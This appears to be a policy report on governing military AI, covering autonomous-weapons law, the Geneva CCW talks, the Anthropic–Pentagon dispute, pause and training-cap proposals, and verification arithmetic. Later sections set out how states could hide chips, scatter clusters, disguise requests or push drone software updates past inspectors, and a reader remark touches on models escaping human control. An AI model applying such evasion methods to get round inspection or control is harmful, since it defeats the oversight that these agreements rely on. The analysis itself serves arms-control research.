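International humanitarian law, the body of rules on how states may fight, already applies to autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) lists three main requirements: attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties in detail. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept that the core of all three duties is part of customary law, which binds every state.

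Suppose a commander sends a drone to search 50 square kilometres for a missile launcher and destroy it without further approval. Engineers can test whether the drone tells launchers from trucks. Proportionality is harder to judge because it depends on whether the launcher is in an empty field or beside a market, and the commander has to decide before knowing which. Limiting the search to uninhabited land, or to 20 minutes, would make that judgment possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where.

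The law also allows AI to propose targets. Under the protocol, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. At Minab, satellite images had shown for years that the school was separate from the military compound, so a better check was feasible. The word "feasible" weakens the rule, because a headquarters that generates 1,000 proposals an hour might claim it had no time for longer checks, even though it chose that pace.

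Article 36 of the protocol requires its members to decide, before they adopt a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews as a matter of policy. Such a review works well for a bomb, which stays the same after approval. But a drone's recognition software may change every few weeks, and an update that helps it find tanks could also make it mistake more buses for tanks. States have not agreed on when a modified system needs a new review. Each state reviews its own weapons and few publish the results, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a review took place.

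No inspectorate enforces these rules. States can prosecute their own soldiers, and the International Criminal Court can prosecute individuals in some cases, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. If an autonomous weapon hits a bus because of a fault nobody foresaw, the state may still owe compensation, but a court may have no one it could convict.

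### The Geneva talks

The main forum for a more specific rule is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and bind only the states that accept them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. One government can therefore block a protocol for everyone, even though it could decline to join.

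A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years to discuss autonomous weapons, and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair and many member states assessed the result at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The non-binding report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that humanitarian law applies, and calls for human judgment and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted the loss of earlier wording on the need for these weapons to be reliable and predictable. That is a serious gap, because a commander can't judge whether an attack is proportionate if nobody can predict how the weapon will behave.

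Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference did not agree, and early on 21 November it settled for a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

In September, Russia was the most open opponent of new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers AI weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for restricting them further, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. At the opening session, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the understanding that non-governmental groups would keep to their areas of expertise and not accuse any state.

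In its statement, the United States praised the experts' report and asked for a multi-year mandate, with subgroups on legal and technical questions. It wanted more work on how existing law applies and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. It neither requested nor rejected a binding treaty there. However, Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed one in November. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) and Mother Jones also name Israel among the opponents.

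China told the September meeting only that it supported the continued development of rules and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. In a paper submitted to the experts in 2022, it had proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The basic characteristics of these weapons include that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can expand their own abilities. A drone that its operator can recall would fall outside that class, so China would probably give up little under such a ban.

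Some resistance to an immediate treaty came from states that were not trying to avoid limits. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. Austria responded to such caution by saying that another round of deliberation would not settle the remaining disagreements. Ukraine, whose drones already steer themselves through the last part of an attack, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua, citing The Guardian.

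The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. One of them, Stop Killer Robots (2026), had already advised states in August to take a procedural option if consensus failed. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. But the article also requires states to adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus.

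The 2023 mandate asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The new mandate asks for an instrument, which is modest progress. It avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The conference did not decide which weapons the instrument would prohibit and which it would only regulate. Under the consensus rule, any state can block the result in 2028. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it, so even one adopted in late 2028 would probably bind no state before mid-2029.

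Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The closest precedent is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW after consensus there had produced only partial restrictions. It greatly reduced the use and trade of these mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European states near Russia began leaving in 2025. An autonomous weapons treaty without the major powers might similarly stigmatise the weapons and restrain many countries, but few of those building the most advanced ones.

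### National and EU law

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, one of the world's broadest AI laws, excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" keeps some dual-use products within the law. A company that sells the same image-recognition program to police forces and an army still has to follow the act when it sells to the police, but the act leaves the army's use of the program to national governments and international law.

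The main US policy, Directive 3000.09, forbids building or fielding certain weapons without approval, but an approved weapon may select and attack people by itself. Apart from a loosely worded duty to allow for human judgment, the January 2023 text mainly requires the two senior reviews described earlier. It does not require a human in the loop or ban autonomous weapons, although press reports often describe it as requiring the former and some describe it as a ban.

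The directive has important exemptions. A drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. A supervised system that defends a ship or base against a sudden or massed attack is also exempt from senior review, provided it doesn't select people as targets. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons. Because it is a policy on weapons, it apparently doesn't cover software such as Maven that only proposes targets either. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

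Congress has added little beyond reporting duties. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports help Congress object, but the Pentagon could still loosen the directive before reporting the change.

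The 2025 act also sets out a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". This policy covers more steps than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024. But it states only what should happen, carries no penalty, and does not specify how much of the warning and advice reaching the president may come from AI.

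### Political promises

A political declaration has no legal force, so its effect depends on whether governments choose to honor it. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train staff about automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These measures address real weaknesses, but nobody checks whether states carry them out, and neither Russia nor China has joined. The first version also called for human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, but the United States dropped that passage from the November 2023 version, before most states joined.

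Support for the declarations issued at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has fallen. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of principles, and the United States and China did not. The United States had backed both earlier texts, so a change of government was enough to end its support.

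On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November. China called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement the next day. As announced, the arrangement lets the two governments talk but forbids nothing. It could still prevent an accident from escalating, provided the state responsible knows what its systems have done.

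### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can limit military use through its contract or by training its model to refuse certain tasks. By Anthropic's account, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. UA.News' *Anthropic seeks rehearing in Pentagon supply chain risk case* reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract in July. In September the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

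Neither exception would have kept Claude out of targeting. If Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications in the war with Iran, as Military Times reported, people still formally approved the strikes. Anthropic's limit on weapons concerned action without that approval, so it allowed Claude to do much of the work leading up to approval.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how a government uses its tools. It also raised a security concern, that Anthropic might keep access to its model after delivery or alter it. A commander has reason to worry about software that might refuse an order halfway through an operation. But that is a reason to buy another model or test this one thoroughly, and the government did much more than that.

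On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The label, historically used for foreign adversaries, required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 4 March Hegseth sent formal notices under two laws, which led to two court cases.

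In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and said that a department with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. On 27 August she permanently blocked the designation under the first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company had no hidden access to models on national security systems. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also noted in her ruling that days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its technology, which would have treated it as essential.

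In the second case, which concerned the procurement law 41 U.S.C. 4713, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work the department considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because this law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The two rulings therefore conflict less than they appear to, since Lin was mainly concerned with the government's motive, while the majority thought the law did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part.

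The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. The law covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the judges read "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling it. That could describe every leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's Astra refuses most forbidden cyber requests. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that a law aimed at hostile foreign actors now presumptively covers every government contractor. That may overstate the ruling, since the department would still have to show a security risk, but the argument has some merit for AI suppliers.

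On 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and prohibit contractors from using it in their work for the department. The appeals ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products.

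### How far private restraint goes

Anthropic kept its two limits despite serious consequences, but this did not stop the Pentagon from pursuing either use with another model. The department has since cleared Anthropic's rivals for its classified networks and put more of their models on GenAI.mil. A supplier's refusal restrains a state only if the other capable suppliers refuse too. If five companies each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is only about 33%. The treatment of Anthropic probably makes each company less willing to refuse, and a state can also download an open-weight model without any company's consent.

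Refusal caused some delay. The Washington Post, quoted in The Week, described Claude as "deeply embedded" in military systems, and the Pentagon kept using it in Iran after saying it would move away from the model. Replacing a model takes longer when staff have built tools and routines around it. A supplier therefore has the most influence before a rival's model is ready, perhaps for a few months.

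The company also has difficulty checking compliance. If Anthropic has no access to Claude on a classified network, as Lin found, it can't see whether users there keep to the contract. Training the model to refuse a task avoids this problem, because the limit is part of the model wherever it runs and needs no monitoring. But the appeals court accepted this kind of built-in refusal as a reason to exclude the supplier.

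## What would a pause or cap on AI leave armed forces free to do?

No government has agreed to pause AI development or to cap the computing power used for training. Two detailed proposals for such an agreement aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work. Neither is mainly about war. An agreement that only stopped the training of stronger models would leave armed forces free to run as many copies of their existing models as their chips allowed.

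### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its central proposal, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents it as a wish list.

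The economist Li Gan summarises the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The two governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent.

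Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan for a general audience, report that about 99% of the world's AI compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. They estimate that verification hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results.

Gan's summary lists controls on chips, training and research, but no rule on weapons, classified sites or what armed forces may do with finished models. The summary may have left one out, but a pause in development does not create such a rule by itself. If nothing else in the agreement restricted military use, armed forces would have five years to use AI that matched top experts. That is well above professional level and would be enough for every task in the order of delegation predicted earlier, from travel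 forms to strategic warning.

Five years under a pause or cap might increase military use of AI more than five years of rapid progress would. Armed forces adopt new tools so slowly that today a model is often out of date before they finish adopting it. If the best model stayed the same for five years, even a slow force would have time to organize the work of its headquarters around it.

A pause would also make some military uses of AI safer. Testers could measure a model's errors over years instead of weeks, and a legal review of a weapon would stay valid for longer if the weapon's software rarely changed. But even years of testing would not make up for the lack of wartime data.

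A pause that held back better algorithms would limit how good each AI agent was, but the number of agents could still grow enormously. Readers who discussed the AI Futures Project's announcement describe a plan of this kind, in which compute would keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, the world could run about 1,000 times as many copies of a frozen model after five years. Even if compute doubled only every two years, it could run almost six times as many.

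### A draft treaty with a training cap

The second proposal is stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligence could kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The halt might last for decades.

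The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a run uses. It treats new models differently from further training of models that existed before the treaty:

| Size of training run | New model | Model from before the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

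DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would ban training a new model with that much compute. States would also have 120 days to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities under monitoring. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

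Monitors would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Running existing models would remain legal. Scher and colleagues give current versions of ChatGPT as an example, and the military version on GenAI.mil would presumably be allowed too.

The draft addresses classified sites in Article VII, which allows different verification methods for facilities that matter to national security, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The commentary acknowledges that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, but says the coalition would still have to verify that these sites were not used for "dangerous AI activities". The draft defines these as activities that substantially raise the risk of someone creating superintelligence. Under that definition, an inspector at a military data centre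 would look for a hidden training run but would have no reason to object to a model planning an air campaign.

The draft's articles on training, chips and research do not limit the use of existing models for targeting, espionage, sabotage or autonomous weapons. This is consistent with the treaty's purpose. A ban on military use would also make it harder to recruit the states whose membership matters most.

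A simpler approach would be to exempt military systems altogether. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an essay on agreements between states that distrust each other, finds that cheat-proof verification is especially necessary if military AI is not exempt. An exemption would make inspection easier, but it would also give each state a legal place to hide a training run. The draft's compromise avoids that loophole if the lighter checks work.

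### What armed forces could still improve

Under the draft, a force could also adapt an old model to its own work. A common approximation for the compute needed to train a model is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

With 10²² FLOP, a force could train a model on about 17 billion tokens, or roughly 125,000 long books, without asking anyone's permission. That is probably enough for its manuals, past plans and a large collection of intelligence reports. The estimate assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for each token. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s could do 10²² FLOP in about a week.

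Training runs above the threshold would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the coalition's staff would have supervised access to all the training data. No military would willingly show a rival its secret reports, so most would probably keep their runs below the threshold.

The draft also permits research on specific applications, including "robotics for specific tasks". Software that helps a drone recognise a vehicle would presumably qualify, since it does not advance general intelligence. It also needs far less training than a large language model. The treaty might still slow drone development, because it would ban research into more powerful or more efficient AI chips, and drones depend on efficient chips much more than data centres do.

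The treaty would even give armed forces a new task, since Article XII lets members use cyber sabotage, seize chips or attack AI hardware as a last resort against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. A state that expected to enforce the treaty this way would have another reason to maintain good cyber agents.

Scher and colleagues left inference, the running of existing models, largely unrestricted because in August 2025 it was not obvious that these models could advance AI research much by themselves. They warn that once a model can substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. OpenAI estimates that its agents still fail at many of the tasks involved in building a model, but the 2025 judgment is less secure than it was.

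Plan A would face this problem in full, because its pause begins only when models match top experts. The same expert-level agent could plan an air campaign and work on a stronger model. To prevent work on stronger models, monitors would need to know a good deal about what agents were doing on military networks. Starting a pause later therefore makes it harder to leave military use alone.

### How much could unmonitored chips do?

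Even very good monitoring would miss some chips. The following example shows why the missed chips matter more for running agents than for training a new model. It uses round numbers and is not an estimate of any state's hidden capacity.

Suppose the world has AI chips equal to 20 million H100s, and 1.5% of them lie outside monitoring. That is slightly more than the 1% that Rodriguez and Cox's figure leaves outside large data centres, and comes to 300,000 chips. The number of agents each chip can run is:

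agents per chip = (chip speed × share of speed used) ÷ (2 × parameters × tokens per second)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves a tenth of this in practice, the model again uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and each agent produces 50 tokens a second, then each chip can run about ten agents. The 300,000 chips could therefore run about three million agents, or about one for each person with access to GenAI.mil.

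Training is harder to do on the same hardware. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The table extends this calculation to a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount assumed for a model stronger than the permitted ones.

| Unmonitored chips | Agents | Time to train, 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to train, 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 16 | 160 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
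| 300,000 in separate clusters of 16 | 3 million | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 300,000 in one data centre | 3 million | 56 minutes | 39 days |

If a state could link all 300,000 chips, it could train the stronger model in under six weeks. But Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. Chips scattered to avoid detection would lose most of their value for training, because the chips in one run have to exchange data constantly. The draft would also ban research into ways of training across many small sites. The scattered chips would still be nearly as useful for inference, since agents in different places can work independently.

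Much of this would be legal under the draft treaty. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s stays below the limit for monitoring and has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. An intelligence service could keep such a cluster in an ordinary office and run perhaps 160 agents on it, although the draft forbids states from splitting up larger clusters to avoid the rules.

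The example probably overstates what the hidden agents could achieve. They would need electricity, secure networks and people to direct them, and long documents would slow them down. The example also leaves out most of the agents available to armed forces. At the chip price assumed earlier, the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI infrastructure would buy about three times as many chips as the example hides, and the military could openly run existing models on the chips it bought. A state would have little reason to hide its military agents unless an agreement limited them.

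### Why the response window shrinks

Hidden training remains the larger danger to the agreement. Gan models how long two rival countries, one six months behind the other, would have reason to keep to a pause while their stock of chips grew.

The follower catches up in two ways. Its own research closes a certain amount of the gap each month, and ideas that spread from the leader close a fixed share of whatever gap remains:

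follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Gan sets δ at about 10.6% a month. If the leader stops, the follower advances quickly at first by borrowing the leader's ideas, but slows as fewer are left to borrow. The follower therefore takes 12 months to close a six-month lead.

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research gets twice as fast every year. If the follower begins a secret project a year into the pause, its research runs twice as fast as it would have on the first day. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day, 8.6 if it started after one year, and 5.7 after two. After two years, the leader would have less than half as long to respond, though an observer who compared only the two countries' models would see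 no change.

The next step is to ask whether cheating pays. In Gan's example, each country values the outcomes as follows:

- 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival does not answer in time
- 2.5 for a pause that both keep
- 1.0 for an open race

A cheater who is caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of being caught is at least:

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

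If monitoring uncovers a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that it does so within a window of w months is:

1 − e^(−m × w)

This reaches 32% when m × w is about 0.383. A shorter window (w) therefore requires more intensive monitoring (m), which reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that intensity, the window has to be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

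At month 18.9 of the pause, the time the follower needs to catch up falls below 6.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. The countries could still detect a breakout, but they would no longer have reason to pay for the monitoring.

Gan then changes the terms of the agreement and the assumptions:

| Case | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation lasts until month |
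|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never starts |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Follower has equal compute | 6.9 | Never starts |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous, which raises its value and makes cheating less tempting. The figure of 31.8 months comes instead from the example's assumption that the pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

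### How far to trust the model

These dates follow from assumed inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control. The cost of monitoring is also assumed. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

Different risk assumptions change the result greatly. In the scenario behind the model, a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe for the leading country's programme alone. If governments saw the risk that way, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting after catching a cheater, because a race would be so dangerous. Its threat to restart would not be credible until month 6.1, and cooperation would hold only until month 10.4. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat would be credible from the start, but cooperation would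 be worth so little that it would end almost immediately.

A defence ministry would probably also demand much better detection than the model requires, because generals usually plan for the case in which deterrence fails, while the model's governments care only about average payoffs. A 32% chance of being caught leaves a cheater with a 68% chance of success. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to be about six times as intensive. At Gan's assumed cost, it would consume 5.2 units, more than three times what either country gains by cooperating.

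Gan treats the follower as having won a decisive advantage as soon as its secret model passes the leader's frozen one, although in the example a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final stage of AI development first. A brief lead matters only if the follower can use it. An army that takes 18 months to introduce a new model would gain little from being six months ahead, while a cyber unit might be able to use one within days. How long the follower has a usable advantage therefore depends partly on which military task the stronger model would do.

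The central mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If compute keeps growing, a given hidden share of it can do more research each year, and the same visible lead gives less time. Military demand for more AI agents would add to the problem, because much of the hardware that runs them could also train a new model. A limit on the total number of chips would slow this process and also restrain military use.

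### When would the limits end?

Plan A ends its pause in 2040. Gan's model suggests that a fixed date helps by making a breakout pointless once the restart is closer than the time needed to catch up. But in a five-year pause, that protection would begin only near the end. Each side would also have a reason to collect chips and military data before the race resumed.

The draft treaty would end when certain conditions are met. Scher and colleagues suggest years of success in making AI do what people intend, broad agreement that the methods would work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. To discourage stockpiling, the two leading members could limit how many AI chips are made each year.

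World leaders might also require progress on other dangers, such as unemployment and geopolitical instability, before ending the halt. But if armed forces kept using existing models to speed up targeting and espionage, they could add to the instability that kept the training limits in force. Progress on instability would also be harder to judge than a date, so a government that wanted to leave could claim that the conditions had been met. A fixed date would make leaving early harder to justify, but might force everyone to restart training before it was safe.

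### Too weak, or unworkable?

Some critics think Plan A controls the wrong thing. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers will probably find an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware. Counting chips in large data centres would then achieve little. This critic wants severe limits on who may share new ideas about AI, and ideally a ban on all new models.

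Defenders reply that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. They also worry that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another reader raises the possibility that only the American and Chinese governments would have the efficient algorithm. Each could run it in secret, which would make the agreement less stable than one that kept research open.

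The critics are right that algorithms matter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run that once took 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²⁴, and 1,000 H100s could finish it in seven weeks. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a data centre that small, so their draft restricts research as well as training. However, a few researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect than a data centre.

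Another proposal in the same discussion would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Its supporter thinks this could provide 15 to 30 more years in many cases. The restriction would constrain armed forces more directly than Plan A, because fewer chips would mean fewer agents. But each remaining chip would run better models as algorithms improved, so a small military force of agents could still become much more capable. The AI Futures Project also describes a longer pause, Plan S, as a serious option that might be better than its main recommendation.

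Others reject a pause or cap altogether. Semafor reports that supporters of faster development dismiss the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their proposed treaty, and that it would give up the US lead in AI. Giving up that lead would be a major reversal for the Pentagon.

Yet the critics who want the strictest limits on development do not necessarily want limits on use. The reader who called for a ban on new models would let people keep running the ones already in wide use, because those models probably can't escape human control. That may be a reasonable position on superintelligence, but armed forces already use some of these models to plan operations and choose targets.

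## Why is military use of AI hard to verify?

Plan A and the draft treaty depend mainly on counting chips and detecting large training runs. Military use of a finished model leaves much less evidence, and armed forces have good reasons to keep it secret.

### Four things to check

An inspector might want to know whether chips exist, whether a large training run took place, what people use a model for, or whether a person approved an attack. The confidence ratings in the table are rough judgements.

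| What the inspector checks | Trace it leaves | How a state could hide it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips exist | Buildings, power lines, cooling, purchase records | Smuggle chips or scatter them in small clusters | High for large sites, low for small ones |
| A large training run took place | Weeks of heavy power use, constant traffic between chips | Split up the run or pass it off as ordinary use | Moderate, with equipment inside the data centre |
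| What a model is used for | Requests, answers and logs | Keep them on a closed network, delete or disguise them | Low |
| A person approved an attack | An entry in a log, perhaps a witness | Let software make the entry | Very low |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists what outsiders could check now or soon, including the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference. Large installations are much easier to check than small ones. With cooling, 10,000 H100 chips need roughly 14 megawatts, which takes a large building and a high-capacity grid connection. Sixteen chips need about 22 kilowatts, as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars.

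Verification is also hard because a state has no simple way to prove that it lacks an AI capability, whereas it can prove that it has one by demonstrating it (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). Chips ease this problem because their number is finite. If a state has bought a million chips and inspectors can account for 980,000, at most 20,000 can be doing forbidden work. Nobody outside an army knows how many requests it sends to its models, so inspectors can't calculate how many are unaccounted for.

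### The same data centre and the same drone

Suppose a government data centre runs one model for both the tax office and the army. The tax office asks it to compare aerial photographs of a town with the property register, find buildings missing from the register and rank them by value. The army asks it to do the same for a foreign town to draw up a target list. Both jobs use the same chips, the same model and about the same amount of power, so an inspector could not tell them apart by measuring power use.

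An inspector who could read the requests would probably notice the foreign place names. But if the army replaced them with codes, the two requests might look almost identical. Harack and colleagues make the same point about searches for software flaws, where a defender and an attacker may send the same request and get the same answer, word for word.

Suppose an inspector examines 1,000 attack drones and finds that each waits for its operator to approve a target. The next day the army sends out a software update that lets the drones choose and attack targets by themselves. The airframe, camera, chip and explosive are unchanged, and the army could restore the old software before the inspector's next visit. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem.

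These examples combine two difficulties that Vaynman and Volpe treat separately in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Some technologies are hard to distinguish from their civilian versions, so inspectors need to look closely. Some are used throughout the armed forces and the economy, so close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets. Among the 24 military technologies Vaynman and Volpe examined, states had agreed on almost no limits for those with both problems. This group, which they call the "dead zone", includes drones and cyber weapons. A general model that does both tax work and military targeting seems to belong there too.

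### Enough transparency, but not too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman wanted to know why rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both would save money. Fear of cheating is an incomplete answer, because a state could open its bases to prove that it was keeping its word. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the access needed to prove compliance often gives away too much else. In simplified form, an agreement has to meet two requirements:

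- **Transparency:** chance of catching a cheat × what the cheat then loses ≥ what cheating would gain
- **Security:** what the inspecting side could gain by exploiting what it learns ≤ what it gains by keeping the agreement

If no level of access satisfies both, the two sides can't make a deal that either would trust.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. France would not accept general limits without inspections. The powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War even though, on Coe and Vaynman's reading, it had nothing to hide. It feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow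 Saddam Hussein.

The same analysis applies to a classified data centre. In an invented example, the agreement is worth 10 units to each side, and a secret violation would gain the cheater 4. Inspectors therefore need at least a 40% chance of detecting the violation, and what they learn must be worth no more than 10 units to their own government.

| Access | Chance of catching a forbidden training run | Chance of catching forbidden use for targeting | Value of the secrets exposed |
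|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures only | 30% | 0% | 1 |
| Chip counts and power meters inside | 60% | 5% | 5 |
| Reading requests and answers | 95% | 60% | 30 |

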